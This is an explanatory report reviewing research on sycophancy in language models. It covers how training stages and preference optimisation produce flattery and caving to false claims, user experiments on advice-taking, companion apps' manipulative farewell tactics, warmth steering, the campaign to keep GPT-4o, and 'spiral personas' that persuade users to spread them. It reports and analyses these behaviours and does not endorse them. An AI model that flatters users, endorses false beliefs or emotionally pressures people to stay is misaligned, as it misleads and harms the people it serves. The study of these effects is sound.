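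The study adds some evidence that training for approval can make a model less honest, but the effect is smaller and less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. Its models wrote advertising copy and posts, not replies in a conversation, so the study is more relevant to chatbots that businesses pay for, such as OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, than to ChatGPT.

### How flattering models are before preference training

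Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, asked how much sycophancy preference training adds. They used three small models whose developers have published versions from each stage of training: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Three tests measured different kinds of sycophancy:

- **Pushback:** how often the model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user argues
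- **Opinions:** how often it agrees with a user's stated views on subjects such as politics and philosophy
- **Social:** how often it validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts their framing when they ask for advice

| Test | Model | After pre-training | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
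| Pushback | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

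In every comparison, the fine-tuned model already scored at least 92 per cent as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Three of those four involved OLMo 3.

The 92 per cent figure slightly understates the effect of preference training. It comes from dividing Tülu 3's score on the opinion test before that training, 84.8 per cent, by its score afterwards, 92.0 per cent. But a neutral model would agree with users half the time on that test. Measured from 50 per cent, about 83 per cent of the final bias was already there before preference training.

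OLMo 3's score on opinions rose by 11.7 points in its last stage of training, one of the largest late increases. In that stage, developers reward the model for answers that a rule can check rather than for user approval. Yang and colleagues do not explain the increase.

They also searched the training data for the source of the flattery. They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanied agreement with the user, then measured how strongly different examples triggered it. Fine-tuning and preference examples triggered it about equally on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. In each model, the four datasets that triggered it most were all fine-tuning datasets.

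That is suggestive, but a model that sees more examples doesn't necessarily learn more from them, since a little preference training can change its answers a lot. In all three model families, the preferred answers also triggered the pattern more than the rejected ones, so preference training did push towards sycophancy, even though the scores often didn't rise.

Approval may also have influenced the new models earlier, through their fine-tuning data. Much of that data came from leading commercial models that had already been through preference training. If those models had learned to flatter people, the new models could have learned to do the same from the data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check this.

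### Why studies of training stages disagree

Other researchers find a bigger change after fine-tuning, partly because they measure different things. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 model versions from five families. They separated how much a user's claim influences a model from how firmly the model held its answer at first.

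Suppose a model gives the correct answer, C, a probability of 0.60 and a wrong answer, B, a probability of 0.15. Yao and colleagues measure the lead of C over B as

ln(0.60 / 0.15) ≈ 1.39.

The user now adds, "I think the answer is B," and the probabilities become 0.45 for C and 0.30 for B. The user's claim reduces C's lead by 0.98, to about 0.41, but the model still answers C. If the model had started with 0.40 for C and 0.25 for B, the lead would have been only 0.47, and the same claim would have changed its answer.

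Post-training made these leads about two to twenty times as large. A released model can therefore change its answers less often even when users' opinions influence it just as much. A test that only counts changed answers would make the model falsely appear to have become less open to influence.

Yao and colleagues found that sycophancy covers two behaviours with different origins. The tendency to give weight to a claim in the question begins in pre-training, and even the pre-trained models gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Giving up an answer when the user objects comes mostly from later training. When a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the pre-trained models mostly kept their answers, while every later version gave up its answer more often than its pre-trained original.

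This caving had already appeared after fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2 it increased at each later stage.

The finding about pre-trained models seems to conflict with the results from Yang and colleagues, whose pre-trained models gave in to pushback more than the fine-tuned ones. But the simulated users in that study gave increasingly elaborate arguments, with reasons and citations, and a model that barely reacts to an objection with no new information might still be swayed by what looks like evidence.

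Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect of preference training in OLMo 3. They asked 1,000 factual questions that the models could answer correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 different ways. OLMo 3 gave in 12 per cent of the time after fine-tuning and 32 per cent after preference training. In Tülu 3, the rate fell slightly.

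The three studies disagree about the size of the effect, and its direction differs between models. Preference training made the OLMo models give in more when users pushed back, but it made Tülu 3 give in less. The details of the training matter more than whether it includes a preference stage.

### How neutral examples can teach a model to cave

Blank and colleagues traced most of OLMo 3's increase to how its developers made the training pairs. For about half the pairs, the developers took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, assuming the large model's answers would be better. But the large model also caved 22.5 times as often as the small one.

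Training on these pairs alone produced a model that caved 35 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the labels, so that the tiny model's answers became the preferred ones, the resulting model caved 0.6 per cent of the time.

The preference pairs contained almost no examples of caving, and they did not reward agreement in general. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6 per cent of the time. Preference training had instead moved the model towards the large model's habits and away from the tiny model's, including habits that the examples didn't visibly show.

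This also made caving hard to eliminate. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of about 260,000 pairs, choosing those that seemed most connected to caving, but caving did not decrease. At least in this case, the cause was spread thinly across the data.

No user or human rater had chosen between these answers. The developers had used model size as a proxy for quality, and for the other pairs they mostly relied on an AI judge. This strongly supports the by-product view. The study covers only models with 7 or 8 billion weights and one kind of sycophancy, but it shows that even a developer who avoids user feedback and checks the examples can end up with a model that gives in to users.

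### When optimisation amplifies flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when preference training makes a model agree more with false claims. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with the claim earns one reward and every answer that corrects it earns another. Training then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

odds after training = odds before training × e^(β × *d*)

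Here *d* is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. If correcting gets the higher reward, *d* is negative and the same training reduces agreement.

Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20 per cent of the time, so the odds are 0.25. The formula gives:

| Reward for agreeing, compared with correcting | Agreement after weak training (β = 1) | Agreement after strong training (β = 4) |
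|---|---|---|
| 0.5 higher | 29% | 65% |
| The same | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 lower | 13% | 3% |

If the model had started out agreeing only 1 per cent of the time, strong training with the higher reward would have raised that to only about 7 per cent. Any flattery a model picks up before preference training therefore gives the reward more to amplify.

In practice, rewards vary between answers, and when training is strong, a few agreeing answers with unusually high scores can have a large effect on what the model learns. Training can then make the model agree with users more often, even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

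Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief or objection to factual questions, then tested several public reward models on them. For each question, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions.

They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, which is essentially how Chai's app chose what to show its users. As the number of replies increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

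This could explain why Yang and colleagues often found little change on average. In the example above, suppose 35 per cent of questions reward agreement by 0.5 and the rest penalise it by 0.5. Weak training would raise agreement from 20 to 29 per cent on the first group and lower it to 13 per cent on the rest. Average agreement would fall slightly, to 19 per cent, even though the model had become more sycophantic on over a third of the questions.

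Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest change to the reward that would prevent the increase, which is a penalty when the model agrees with a false claim. They did not train a model with this correction. To use it, a developer would need a reliable way to detect such agreement, which is difficult when the agreement is only implied.

### Whether users reward flattery more than raters do

The effect of training on approval depends on why people approve. Raters might like an answer because it is kind to the user or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the second reason should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, because anyone who asks a question based on a misconception probably believes it. They predict that training on users' ratings will produce more sycophancy than training on independent raters' judgements, but they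 haven't tested this.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculated, for three datasets of human preferences, how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices, and 8.6 in votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collected judgements from people in five countries.

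These effects are small, and some of the preference was justified, since people often preferred agreement when the user was right. But a model trained on many such cases could still overgeneralize and agree when the user is wrong.

The datasets differed most when a user made an invalid moral claim. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers by 3.4, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. This fits the prediction about users, since Chatbot Arena's votes came from people using the site. But the datasets also differ in their questions and in the instructions raters received, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rating one's own conversation.

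### What commercial pressure could add

The developers of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 used AI models to produce and judge their preference data, and their published recipes don't include feedback from product users. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 still became sycophantic, so models can learn to flatter without a commercial motive behind their training. But studies of these two models can't show whether a company that trains on its customers' approval would make the problem worse.

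There are good reasons to think it could. An open recipe typically uses a fixed set of preferences, whereas a company can gather new feedback after each release, as Meta did with its characters. If the model's responses happen to please people in a new way, the next round of training can reinforce it, as happened with the lies about bookings. A company may also have user profiles, from which a model could learn whom to flatter.

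The tests of open models mostly measure agreement and validation. They don't measure whether a model lies about a failed booking or singles out a gullible user, so a model that scores high after fine-tuning could still learn these behaviors from training on user approval.

Commercial pressure can also affect training even when user approval isn't the reward. A company might fine-tune its model to be warm because warm chatbots sell. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training, which needed no feedback from users, raised the rate of wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 when the user had stated a belief.

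The instructions for an AI judge can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some rules rewarded a model for validating users or avoiding corrections. A small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time after training on rules that emphasised these values, compared with 36.9 per cent after training on rules that suppressed them. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen ones had mixed effects.

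Flattery's appearance early in training doesn't settle why it is there. Developers choose the fine-tuning examples and write the judge's rules, and they may do both with customers' tastes in mind.

A company with live users could measure the effect of approval more directly by training two copies of one fine-tuned model on the same answers, one with the users' own ratings and the other with independent raters' judgements. If the copy trained on users' ratings agreed with more false claims or treated dependent users differently, the company would know that training on user approval had made the model worse.

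## Whether users reward flattery and emotional pressure

A developer gains from a flattering or clingy chatbot only if people like it more, stay longer or come back. HH, the ChatGPT version of April 2025, did well with test users, but it differed from its predecessor in many ways, so its success can't be attributed to flattery alone. Experiments that vary one behaviour at a time provide better evidence, and they mostly find that people like being told they are right and that some kinds of emotional pressure keep them chatting for another minute or two. It is much less clear what people do after the first month.

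### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, almost all on Reddit. Another model judged whether each answer explicitly endorsed or rejected what the person asking had done or planned to do.

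The paper, published in Science, reports that the models endorsed users' actions "49% more often than humans". A table in the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title shows that this is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase of 49 per cent. Among answers that took a clear side, humans endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time, while the models did so 87 per cent of the time on average, with a range of 77 to 94 per cent. The gap is about 48 percentage points, which makes the models more than twice as likely as humans to endorse the action. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes the published chart the same way, with models 38 to 55 points above the human figure.

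These percentages leave out every answer that took no clear side, which was most of them. If one counts all the answers in the preprint's table, the picture changes somewhat:

| | Explicitly endorsed the action | Explicitly rejected it | Took no clear side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| Average of 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% |

The models endorsed people's actions about twice as often as popular Reddit comments did, but the gap was only 13 percentage points. The relative difference was larger for criticism, which the models almost never offered. Popular Reddit comments can be blunt, so a comparison with people's friends might have produced a smaller gap.

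The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the top comment had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. When given statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act in 47 per cent of the answers that took a side. In the preprint, the rate on this test ranged from 22 per cent for a Qwen model to 71 per cent for one from DeepSeek. The tests ran between March and August 2025, so they are weak evidence about the newest models.

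### Whether people prefer to hear that they are right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments to find out how people respond. In the first two, about 800 people each read one of four disputes, imagined themselves as the person at fault, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

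The preprint covered only the first and third experiments, with 1,604 participants, and reported a headline gap of 50 instead of 49. The Science version added the second experiment, bringing the total to 2,405. In that experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the reply more when they thought a person had written it, but the label did not significantly change how much the reply swayed them.

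In the live conversations, the flattering chatbot had these effects compared with the critical one:

| Outcome | Difference on a seven-point scale | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −0.49 | −10% |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +0.46 | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +0.43 | +8% |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 | +9% |
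| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 | +13% |

In the imagined disputes, conviction rose more, by 43 to 62 per cent, and willingness to make amends fell more, by 21 to 28 per cent. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, and 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after the critical reply, compared with 50 per cent after the flattering one.

I expect companies to care most about the last row of the table, but it probably overstates how much they would lose by making their chatbots more honest.

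The critical chatbot had instructions to see the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they were. The experiment compared a chatbot that always approved of the user's actions with one that always condemned them. A chatbot that weighed both sides might have pleased people more than either. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The evidence that participants would return is also only what they said after a single conversation.

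People didn't seem to notice that the flattering chatbot was biased. In the preprint, 7 per cent of its users spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8 per cent of the critical chatbot's users. People who mistake flattery for a fair assessment have no reason to discount it or look for a better adviser.

Ratings from real users support the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential to lead a user to believe something false, adopt the model's moral judgements as their own, or hand over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. For example, a user might ask Claude to write romantic messages and then send them unchanged. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations, depending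 on the domain.

The researchers measured ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. But ratings were well below average in conversations with signs that users had acted on the model's judgements or scripts, often because they regretted it. "It wasn't me," some wrote after sending a message that Claude had drafted.

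Users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings. Such ratings can therefore penalize bad advice that backfires before the user rates it, but not a delusion the user still holds. The comparison is limited because people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

User approval doesn't have to carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues also tested an Anthropic reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 invented prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers. Picking the answers the reward model scored highest didn't increase the rate of disempowering answers much, but it did little to reduce it either.

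### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

A chatbot can use flattery to make a conversation pleasant, or emotional pressure to keep the user from ending it. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied this pressure in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, and found that between about 12 and 23 per cent of conversations on three services included a goodbye. Among some of the longest conversations, the share was over half. A goodbye is a clear signal to the app that it is about to lose the user's attention.

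The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user on six companion apps. After four exchanges it said that it was leaving, and the researchers recorded the companion's reply. They did this 200 times per app and sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

- complaining that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user will miss
- suggesting that leaving will hurt the companion
- pressing the user to answer a question
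- carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye
- telling the user that they may not go, sometimes while pretending to hold them back

Five of the six apps used such tactics. The rate was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.ai and 13.5 on Chai. The average for these five was 37 per cent, which De Freitas said was much larger than the team had anticipated (*‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, Harvard Gazette, 2025). The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used the tactics, and including it would lower the average to 31 per cent.

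Flourish shows that a companion app can politely let people leave. But the audit can't show that the other companies trained their characters to pressure people to stay. Users write many of the characters on Character.ai, and some may want a possessive one. Chai had the lowest rate of such pressure among the five, although it had published a method for rewarding replies that kept people talking.

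To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a plain farewell or one of five tactics to keep them chatting. The experiment did not test ignoring the goodbye, which was a rare tactic. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

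| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Negative reactions among those who wrote back | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | not measured | 46 |
| Hint at something to miss | 3.60 | 4% | 43 |
| Holding the user back | 1.59 | 33% | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 11% | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 6% | 48 |
| Claiming to need the user | 0.93 | 21% | 70 |

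The paper's abstract reports that the tactics increased engagement by up to 14 times, though the averages in the paper work out to nearly 16. Both figures make the effect sound larger than it was, because almost nobody wrote again after a plain farewell. In the most effective tactic, the companion said it wanted to tell the user one more thing, which practically invites a reply. This added about three messages and 82 seconds.

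Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. Of those who wrote back, 75 per cent repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent were polite about it, even when the companion had pretended to grab their arm. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages, but not why they stayed longer, which is consistent with people sending short replies to scold the companion. A developer who measured engagement by counting messages would include these complaints.

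Customers could punish companies that use the cruder tactics. Holding users back and claiming to need them raised their intention to quit the app by more than 20 points and made them more inclined to warn others about it. Hinting that users would miss something if they left kept them longest, yet people who read such a hint were no more likely than the control group to say they would quit the app. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to need a long relationship.

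This also matters for general-purpose chatbots, because ChatGPT's teasers about what it could say next are much more like the hint than like a companion begging. But these participants were talking to an unfamiliar companion in a paid study, and someone who has heard the same hint every night for a month may have learned to ignore it.

### Whether the appeal lasts

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a Llama model that differed in how relationship-seeking they were. A relationship-seeking version might joke, claim to have feelings or express personal interest in the user. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, which was long enough to see some of the novelty wear off.

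The researchers controlled how warm and personal the model was with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that they added to its internal activity as it wrote. Adding the vector at full strength produced the warmest, most personal model in the study, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers could also set intermediate levels, such as half strength, without relying on written instructions that users might override.

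In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired slightly of the relationship-seeking versions and had grown to like the others. If both trends continued linearly, the lead would disappear after about eleven more sessions, though it might well level off first. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

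Attachment, by contrast, increased. Participants with a relationship-seeking version were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. But they felt less understood as the weeks passed, and their emotional and social health at the end was no better than among people with the colder versions.

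Kirk and colleagues compare this to the difference between liking something and wanting it. They classed 23 per cent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would show this pattern. The classification is based on trends in four weeks of survey answers, so it is far from a diagnosis of addiction.

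The version with half-strength warmth was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the full-strength version put some people off. The researchers estimate that a typical model released in 2025 sat at 0.28 on the same scale. If so, a company could have made its chatbot more appealing by making it somewhat warmer, but would have had a reason to stop before the warmth put users off.

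In a trial like this one, a company would see the warm model's advantage fade if it asked people how much they enjoyed each conversation, but grow if it asked whether they would miss the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues can't say which of the two measures predicts whether people keep using a chatbot, because their participants had agreed to talk to it every weekday.

### What heavy use shows

If attachment keeps people coming back, the most attached users should be among the heaviest. Two 2025 studies by OpenAI and MIT found the worst mental and social outcomes among the heaviest users, but they can't show whether heavy use caused those outcomes, because neither controlled how much people used ChatGPT. One surveyed existing users. The other randomly assigned its 981 participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but let them decide how long to talk.

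The random assignment can't show whether heavy use of ChatGPT made people lonelier or lonely people used it more. The trial by Kirk and colleagues, which did control how warm the model was, found no effect on average well-being over four weeks.

Research on delusions has the same problem. *Characterizing the spiral*, by Moore and colleagues, found that conversations tended to continue when a chatbot endorsed a user's delusions or told them they had grand significance. Such replies may encourage people to carry on, but someone experiencing a delusion may also have more to say and draw out more of these replies.

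Whether chatbots make people lonely matters less for a company's incentives than for users' health, because a lonely person who talks to a chatbot for three hours a day raises the engagement figures either way.

### Users who notice

Some people recognise flattery and dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from July to December 2025. One user deliberately proposed weak start-up ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Others compared its answers with those of Claude or Gemini, pretended to be someone else, or noticed that its answer changed when they rephrased a question.

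Many people found the praise merely irritating, particularly when it delayed the answer. In about 9 per cent of the discussion, people raised more serious concerns, such as ChatGPT encouraging users to cut off friends who disagreed with them. But some people who were isolated or dealing with trauma wanted an affirming chatbot and said it helped them.

The researchers found these posts by searching for words associated with flattery, so the figures don't show how many users mind it. Complaints also don't show that people stop using ChatGPT. Many users instead wrote instructions telling it to be more critical, which solved their problem without OpenAI losing a customer. If the users who resent flattery switch it off and the rest enjoy it, a company may lose very little by leaving it on by default.

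Combining flattery with a very friendly manner can still make people trust a chatbot less. Noshin and colleagues cite an experiment in which this happened because people found the chatbot inauthentic. The first experiment in the Science paper, which used imagined disputes, found something related. When replies had a warm, chatty tone, the flattering chatbot lost nearly all its advantage in how much people trusted its integrity, but it was still just as good at convincing them that they were in the right.

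### When a short test picks the wrong model

A company that tests a new version for a week or a month sees the early appeal of flattery but may miss users leaving later. In an invented example, a plain chatbot loses 10 per cent of its subscribers every month. A flattering one loses only 8 per cent in the first month, but 11 per cent each month after that, as people tire of it or discover that its advice was bad.

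| | Plain chatbot | Flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers left after one month | 90% | 92% |
| After three months | 73% | 73% |
| After twelve months | 28% | 26% |
| Average number of monthly payments per subscriber | 10.0 | 9.4 |

A one-month test would favour the flattering chatbot, even though that chatbot would earn about 6 per cent less than an honest one in the long run. If the flattering chatbot instead lost 9 per cent a month after the first, it would earn more, and giving honest advice would cost the developer money. The one-month test would give the same result in both cases.

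We would need evidence from beyond the first month to tell which case is more common. Chai's 2023 experiment found higher retention after 30 days when the app chose replies to please or hold users, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues lasted four weeks. Both end at about the point where the two invented cases begin to differ. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps have high long-run churn despite their long sessions. This could be because emotional pressure wears people out, or because people download a companion out of curiosity and lose interest.

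A company with millions of users could test whether flattery keeps them subscribed by giving a small, randomly chosen group a less flattering version for a year, then comparing the share of each group that still subscribes. Until a company does this, its staff may sincerely believe that users want flattery, because all their tests end while users still want it.

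## Whether anyone gains from models that win believers and followers

Someone who uses a chatbot every day is worth money to its maker even if they never mention it to anyone. A follower also promotes, defends or obeys the chatbot, and it is less obvious who benefits from that. The loyalty may be to a particular model or persona, to the company that makes it, or to a person or cause that the model favours. People can have one of these loyalties without the others. For example, many of those who fought hardest to keep GPT-4o were furious with OpenAI.

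### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days. It retired the model for good on 13 February 2026. Both removals set off protests under the hashtag #keep4o. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, quotes a marketer in Arizona who credited GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide and said that "getting rid of it is evil."

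*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from nine days of the August protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13 per cent described depending on it for work or similar tasks, and 6 per cent did both. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and most fitted none of Lai's categories.

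*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the campaign to keep GPT-4o until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a relationship, 31 per cent its style or the quality of its answers, 29 per cent users' rights and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent. A post could count towards two reasons. Wu used a small OpenAI model to sort the posts, so these shares are approximate.

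Not all of these people were followers. A designer who has spent a year learning to work with one model has an ordinary customer's complaint when it disappears, which is different from the loss felt by the user who wrote "Rest in latent space, my love."

The campaigners were a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement, it said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, puts that at about 100,000 people, while the Journal said it could be hundreds of thousands. The percentage probably understates the model's appeal, because only people paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat.

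OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week show signs of "potentially heightened" emotional attachment to ChatGPT in general. The same share of ChatGPT's current audience of 1.2 billion would be 1.8 million people.

That estimate is uncertain, because false alarms can make up a large share of the people a detector flags when what it detects is rare. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of users are really attached, and the detector catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.07 per cent of everyone else. It would report 0.15 per cent, and nearly half of those would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its figures may change materially. It hasn't said how many of the attached users preferred GPT-4o, and many of them may never have defended a chatbot in public.

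### Why devoted users can cost a company money

People involved in training GPT-4o told the Journal that OpenAI staff credited the model with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. But it was the default for everyone then, and the people who still chose it in 2026 were worth much less to the company. At $20 a month, 100,000 subscribers would bring in $24 million a year, and 500,000 would bring in $120 million. OpenAI would lose the whole sum only if they all cancelled. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some subscribers did cancel in August 2025.

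OpenAI had to weigh this revenue against the harm the model might do. Shortly before the retirement, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered breakdowns, or in at least one case killed someone else. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI was scrapping GPT-4o partly because it found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. A support group, the Human Line Project, says that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it has compiled involve GPT-4o. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days and would appear in many cases even if it were no worse than other models.

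Devoted users also make it harder for a company to change its product. In October 2025, questions about GPT-4o overwhelmed all others at a public session with Sam Altman. Before the model's final retirement, OpenAI staff worked on how to announce it without upsetting people. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that users of a model built to be emotionally attuned can come to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety problem. After OpenAI first tried to remove GPT-4o, protests helped keep it in service for another six months, though only for paying users.

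A company that replaces its models every few months would therefore prefer customers to be attached to the product rather than to any one version of it. OpenAI's next steps fit that preference. The company says feedback from GPT-4o's admirers "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendly tone and adjust the model's warmth. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) points out that OpenAI released a warmer ChatGPT only weeks after publishing its estimate of how many users were attached.

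That sequence looks bad, but OpenAI was working to reduce dependence at the time, and a model can be warm without making users dependent on it. When clinicians compared answers to people showing signs of emotional reliance, they found 42 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on what users preferred, and some of them came to love it, but no published evidence suggests that the company wanted the model to have defenders.

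### Adele Lopez's account of spiral personas

Some users have gone beyond defending a model and tried to spread a persona. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (September 2025) describes chatbot characters that claim to have awakened and persuade users to help them. Lopez calls them "spiral personas" because so many of them talk about spirals, along with recursion and consciousness.

Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, and possibly thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites, and pieced together a typical sequence. In April 2025, a user reports having "awakened" an AI, nearly always ChatGPT running GPT-4o. By May, the user is posting manifestos written by the AI persona. The user then starts a project with it, such as a forum or a campaign for AI rights. By July, the chatbot may be writing almost everything posted from the account.

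Two kinds of text help these personas spread. "Seeds" are prompts designed to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores" are files that preserve a particular persona so that it can continue elsewhere. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT after GPT-5 launched, and they produced this kind of persona about half the time. Users also moved their personas to other companies' models, often at the chatbot's suggestion.

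Lopez found almost no examples from before January 2025 and a sharp rise around the start of April. That timing suggests OpenAI's update of 27 March is a more likely cause than the notorious one a month later. The strongest predictors seemed to be heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. The phenomenon became less common in August, after OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, and by December about half of the original cases were still active.

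The essay is good evidence that this pattern exists, but it can't show what share of users the pattern affected, because Lopez searched for accounts that fitted it. Lopez drew the predictors from what people happened to reveal about themselves, without a comparison group. Lopez thinks most of the personas harmed their users by reinforcing false beliefs, but also describes many cases as benign and says it is still unclear what the phenomenon is.

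One reader objected in the comments that "parasite" is the wrong word. The reader argued that if people sincerely believe a conscious being is trapped in a chatbot, spreading its messages is misguided kindness, and we can't explain their behaviour without mentioning that belief. The reader compared leaving it out to describing Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them put up large buildings, without mentioning what Christians believe.

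Lopez replied that the relationship may harm a user even if the user's motives are good, and that the chatbots also gave people an inflated sense of their own importance. A sincere believer is still a follower if the belief is false and came from the chatbot. But the remedy may be better information about what a chatbot is rather than treatment for an illness.
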